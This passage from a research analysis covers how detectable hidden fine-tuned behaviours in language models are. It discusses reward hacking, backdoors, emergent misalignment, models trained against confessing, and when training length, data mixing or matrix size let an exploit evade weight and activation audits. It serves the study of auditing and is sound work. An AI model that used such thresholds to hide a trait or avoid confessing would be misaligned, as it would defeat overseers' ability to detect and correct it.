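In a second experiment, the researchers kept all 40,000 documents about a false fact and mixed in up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000, the investigating agents' average score no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 in any setting. A score of 2 requires identifying only the rough subject of the training. With 80,000, steered text resembled the training documents only slightly more than ordinary answers did, although some relevant tokens remained for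 Qwen3 1.7B.

The models trained on the largest mixture took three times as many training steps as those trained only on false facts, and ended up further from the base model. But removing the average activation shift harmed their predictions of the false-fact documents only about half as much. If training length alone determined how readable a change is, these models should have had the stronger trace.

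Mixing in ordinary text also made some models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. When the researchers retrained the models with emergent misalignment on bad financial, medical or sports advice mixed with ordinary chats, the trace in the average activation difference weakened, but the misaligned behaviour persisted, with only a slight reduction in some cases. An agent with the lens still did better on these models than an agent without it that could send 50 prompts.

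Reward hacking that arises in reinforcement learning is probably closer to the mixed case. A longer run gives the model more chances to learn an exploit, but it usually also includes more varied tasks. The order of training may matter too. The narrow fine-tuning came last in these experiments, so we can't tell from them how much of its trace would remain after a long period of other training.

In AuditBench, training length is also confounded with training method. Under the settings that Sheshadri and colleagues report, training a behaviour took 5,000 steps on 40,000 synthetic documents but 750 steps on 6,000 conversations. The models trained on documents were easier to audit, perhaps partly because they were trained for almost seven times as many steps. A more likely reason is that the documents described the behaviour in words.

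### A simple model of training length

A simple model shows when longer training should make an exploit easier to detect. It is a rough estimate and has not been fitted to any data. Suppose that every training step moves the weights by an amount s in the direction of the exploit. Random variation in the training examples also moves them by a typical amount d per step, each time in an independent direction. After T steps,

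signal = s × T

noise = d × √T

signal-to-noise ratio = (s/d) × √T

The random movements partly cancel. Their squared lengths add up on average, so the length of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If s is 0.1 and d is 1, the signal and the noise are both 10 after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps, the signal is 1,000 and the noise is 100. Training 100 times as long therefore raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10.

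The distances in the table allow a partial check. With 256 times as many steps, a constant push would move the weights 256 times as far, and random drift only 16 times as far. In full fine-tuning, the distance grew about 270-fold, close to what a constant push would produce. With LoRA, it grew about 3,300-fold, more than any sequence of equal-sized steps could produce. The researchers did the updates in bfloat16, so rounding may have erased much of the change in the shorter runs.

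This check covers one small model and 256 steps. It also provides no evidence about an exploit, because the constant push includes everything the training conversations have in common, such as their style.

Several assumptions of the model could fail in a real run:

- **The learning rate may fall.** If it falls steadily to zero over the whole run, the ratio is about 13% lower but still grows with √T. If it falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the step number, going from 100 to 10,000 steps less than doubles the ratio.
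- **The push may start late or stop early.** There is no push towards a hack before the model first samples it, and GRPO has little left to reinforce once almost every answer hacks. If the model masters a hack by step 1,000 and then trains on other tasks until step 100,000, the drift grows tenfold while the signal stays the same. The ratio falls to a tenth of its earlier value.
- **The direction may change.** In Deng and colleagues' hacking run, the main update directions at steps 20 and 80 agreed less than in a clean run. Pushes in different directions do not add up as the model assumes.
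- **Honest learning is not random drift.** If training pushes the weights towards better coding five times as strongly as towards a hack, the coding change will be five times as large however long the run lasts.

The last problem is probably the most serious for reward hacking, because more training does not help. Subtracting a control model's weights could help, but the combined drift of the two runs would be √2 times as large as that of one run, so reaching the same signal-to-noise ratio would take twice as many steps.

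Evidence from actual checkpoints is mixed. Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor responded to most triggers by step 100, well before the backdoors matured, so detection does not always require a long training run. But EleutherAI's estimates of rare exploits fell sharply between two checkpoints even as training on exploits continued.

### A simple model of matrix size

The size of the weight matrices matters if an examiner looks for an exploit among the strongest singular directions of ΔW. Suppose that the exploit adds a single term of strength θ to an m by n matrix, and everything else in ΔW is independent random noise with standard deviation σ per entry. A standard result from random matrix theory says that, for large matrices, the term stands out only if

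θ > σ × (mn)^(1/4)

The threshold is 32σ for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and 64σ for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so making the matrix four times as wide doubles the strength that the exploit's term needs. Below the threshold, the strongest direction of ΔW is almost unrelated to the exploit.

Just above the threshold, the direction is still blurred. In a square matrix, the squared cosine similarity between the strongest direction found and the true one is about

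1 − (threshold/θ)²

At 1.1 times the threshold, the cosine similarity is only about 0.42, so the words read from the direction might make little sense. At twice the threshold, the similarity is about 0.87.

Combining this with the model of training length gives an estimate of how many steps are needed. If θ grows by s per step and the drift of each weight is d√T, the term stands out once

T > (d/s)² × √(mn)

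If s and d are equal, this happens after 1,024 steps in the smaller matrix and 4,096 in the larger one. On these assumptions, a model with matrices four times as wide needs four times as much training before the exploit can be detected.

However, the conclusion depends on what stays the same as the model grows. If the exploit moves every weight by the same coherent amount in both matrices, θ is four times as large in the wider one while the threshold only doubles, so the exploit would be easier to find in the larger model. Developers also often choose lower learning rates for larger models, which reduces both the drift and the push. Larger models usually have more layers, so the exploit could be spread over more matrices, each with a weaker term.

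The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful. The gradient from a small group of answers tends to be concentrated in a few directions, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments the changes formed stripes along particular rows and columns. Such structured noise can have strong singular directions of its own, in which case an exploit would have to be stronger than the formula implies to be detected.

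An examiner who already knows which direction to check can avoid most of the problem. Along one fixed pair of input and output directions, the noise has standard deviation σ regardless of the matrix's size. A term of strength 3σ would be noticeable there, whereas an unguided search of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would need a term stronger than 64σ. This favours methods such as contrastive weight arithmetic, which construct a direction for a trait in advance, if that direction is accurate and the honest changes do not also point along it.

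### Comparisons between small and large models

The organisms used to test the Activation Difference Lens have between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. Minder and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the agents' scores, with separate effects for the model under investigation, the type of organism, access to the lens and other factors. For most of the investigated models, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Gemma 2 9B had a modest negative effect, but it was used only for organisms with a secret word, so its effect is little evidence about size.

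The study's closest comparison of model sizes is between Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 32B, which belong to the same family and learned the same five false facts. The lens revealed relevant traces in both. But two sizes cannot establish a trend, and the researchers did not repeat the tests with fewer documents or mixed data on the 32B model. Family matters even among small models. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts reduced the trace in Llama 3.2 1B to the level measured without fine-tuning, but left a readable trace in Qwen3 1.7B.

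Perplexity differencing worked on most model organisms across an even wider range of sizes, which shows that size does not prevent detection in narrowly trained models. But the small and large organisms often had different behaviours and came from different research groups, so the results do not show how much size affects detection.

AuditBench could support a better comparison because Sheshadri and colleagues trained its behaviours into both Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B with the same data and methods. Their main audits used only the Llama models. For the Qwen versions, they checked that the models had the behaviours and rarely confessed to them. Even a full set of audits on both would not separate the effect of model size from that of model family.

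Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters allow an indirect comparison of model sizes. They got Llama 3.3 70B to describe two AuditBench behaviours more often than they got Qwen 3 14B to describe AuditBench behaviours in general. This might mean that larger models are better at describing what they learned, but the two models' adapters also had different training data, and two behaviours are a small sample.

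The training method can greatly affect detectability even when model size stays the same. In the audits of Llama 3.3 70B, the average success rate was 51.3% for models that learned from documents and received the simpler training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that learned from conversations and received the stronger training. Someone comparing a small model trained one way with a large model trained the other way could easily mistake this difference for an effect of size.

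An older paper, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), found a clearer effect of model size, but on the persistence of backdoors rather than their detectability. Backdoors survived later safety training best in the largest models tested. This makes them harder to remove but not necessarily harder to find. They might even be easier to find in a larger model, if later training erases less of their trace.

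### An experiment that would settle it

No published study appears to have varied training length and model size together while looking for a hidden exploit tendency. Such an experiment could use the *Countdown-Code* task, where hacks are easy to recognise. The Qwen 3 family would suit it because it includes models with 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights. The 14- and 32-billion-weight models both have a residual stream of 5,120 numbers but different numbers of layers, so comparing them would help separate the effects of width and depth.

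Researchers could first fine-tune each model on the same solutions, including a small share that cheat, since many models do not discover the hack by themselves. They would then train one copy with GRPO on tasks with the loophole and a control copy on the same tasks without it, saving both after 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 steps. With five random seeds, this would make 50 training runs and 300 saved models.

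Both copies would already have been fine-tuned on the cheating solutions, so comparing them would measure only what GRPO adds, not the tendency left by that fine-tuning.

At each checkpoint, the researchers would estimate how often the model hacks and apply several detection methods without telling the examiner which copies had the loophole. The control copies would set the false alarm rate. The probability that a method would score all five loophole copies above all five controls by chance is 1 in 252.

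A large model might learn the hack faster than a small one, so comparing the models only after equal numbers of training steps would be misleading. The researchers should also compare checkpoints at which the models have the same estimated probability of hacking. They would need to repeat some runs with a different learning rate, and others with more varied training tasks, because a difference in detectability between model sizes could otherwise come from the training settings.

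*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a limited number of parameters on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers can bring out hidden behaviours without knowledge of their triggers. This method would be a useful addition to the weight and activation methods described earlier. The evidence for it comes from controlled settings, and it has not yet been compared with other auditing methods. The experiment could test whether it works at earlier checkpoints than the other methods do.

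*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* addresses the problem that ordinary changes grow along with the hidden one. Its reference model learns to reproduce the suspect model's activations on a small set of harmless texts. If the reference model learns most of the ordinary changes this way, a long training run might do less to hide an exploit. But the harmless texts must not trigger the exploit, or the reference model could learn to reproduce that too.

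The results would also test the simple models. Going from 1.7 to 8 billion weights doubles the width of Qwen 3's residual stream from 2,048 to 4,096. If the drift per weight and the strength of the push stayed the same, an unguided search of the singular directions should need about twice as many steps in the larger model, while a search along a known direction should need about the same number in both. If the exploit were easier to find in the larger model, the researchers could measure σ and θ in its weight difference to see which assumption had failed.
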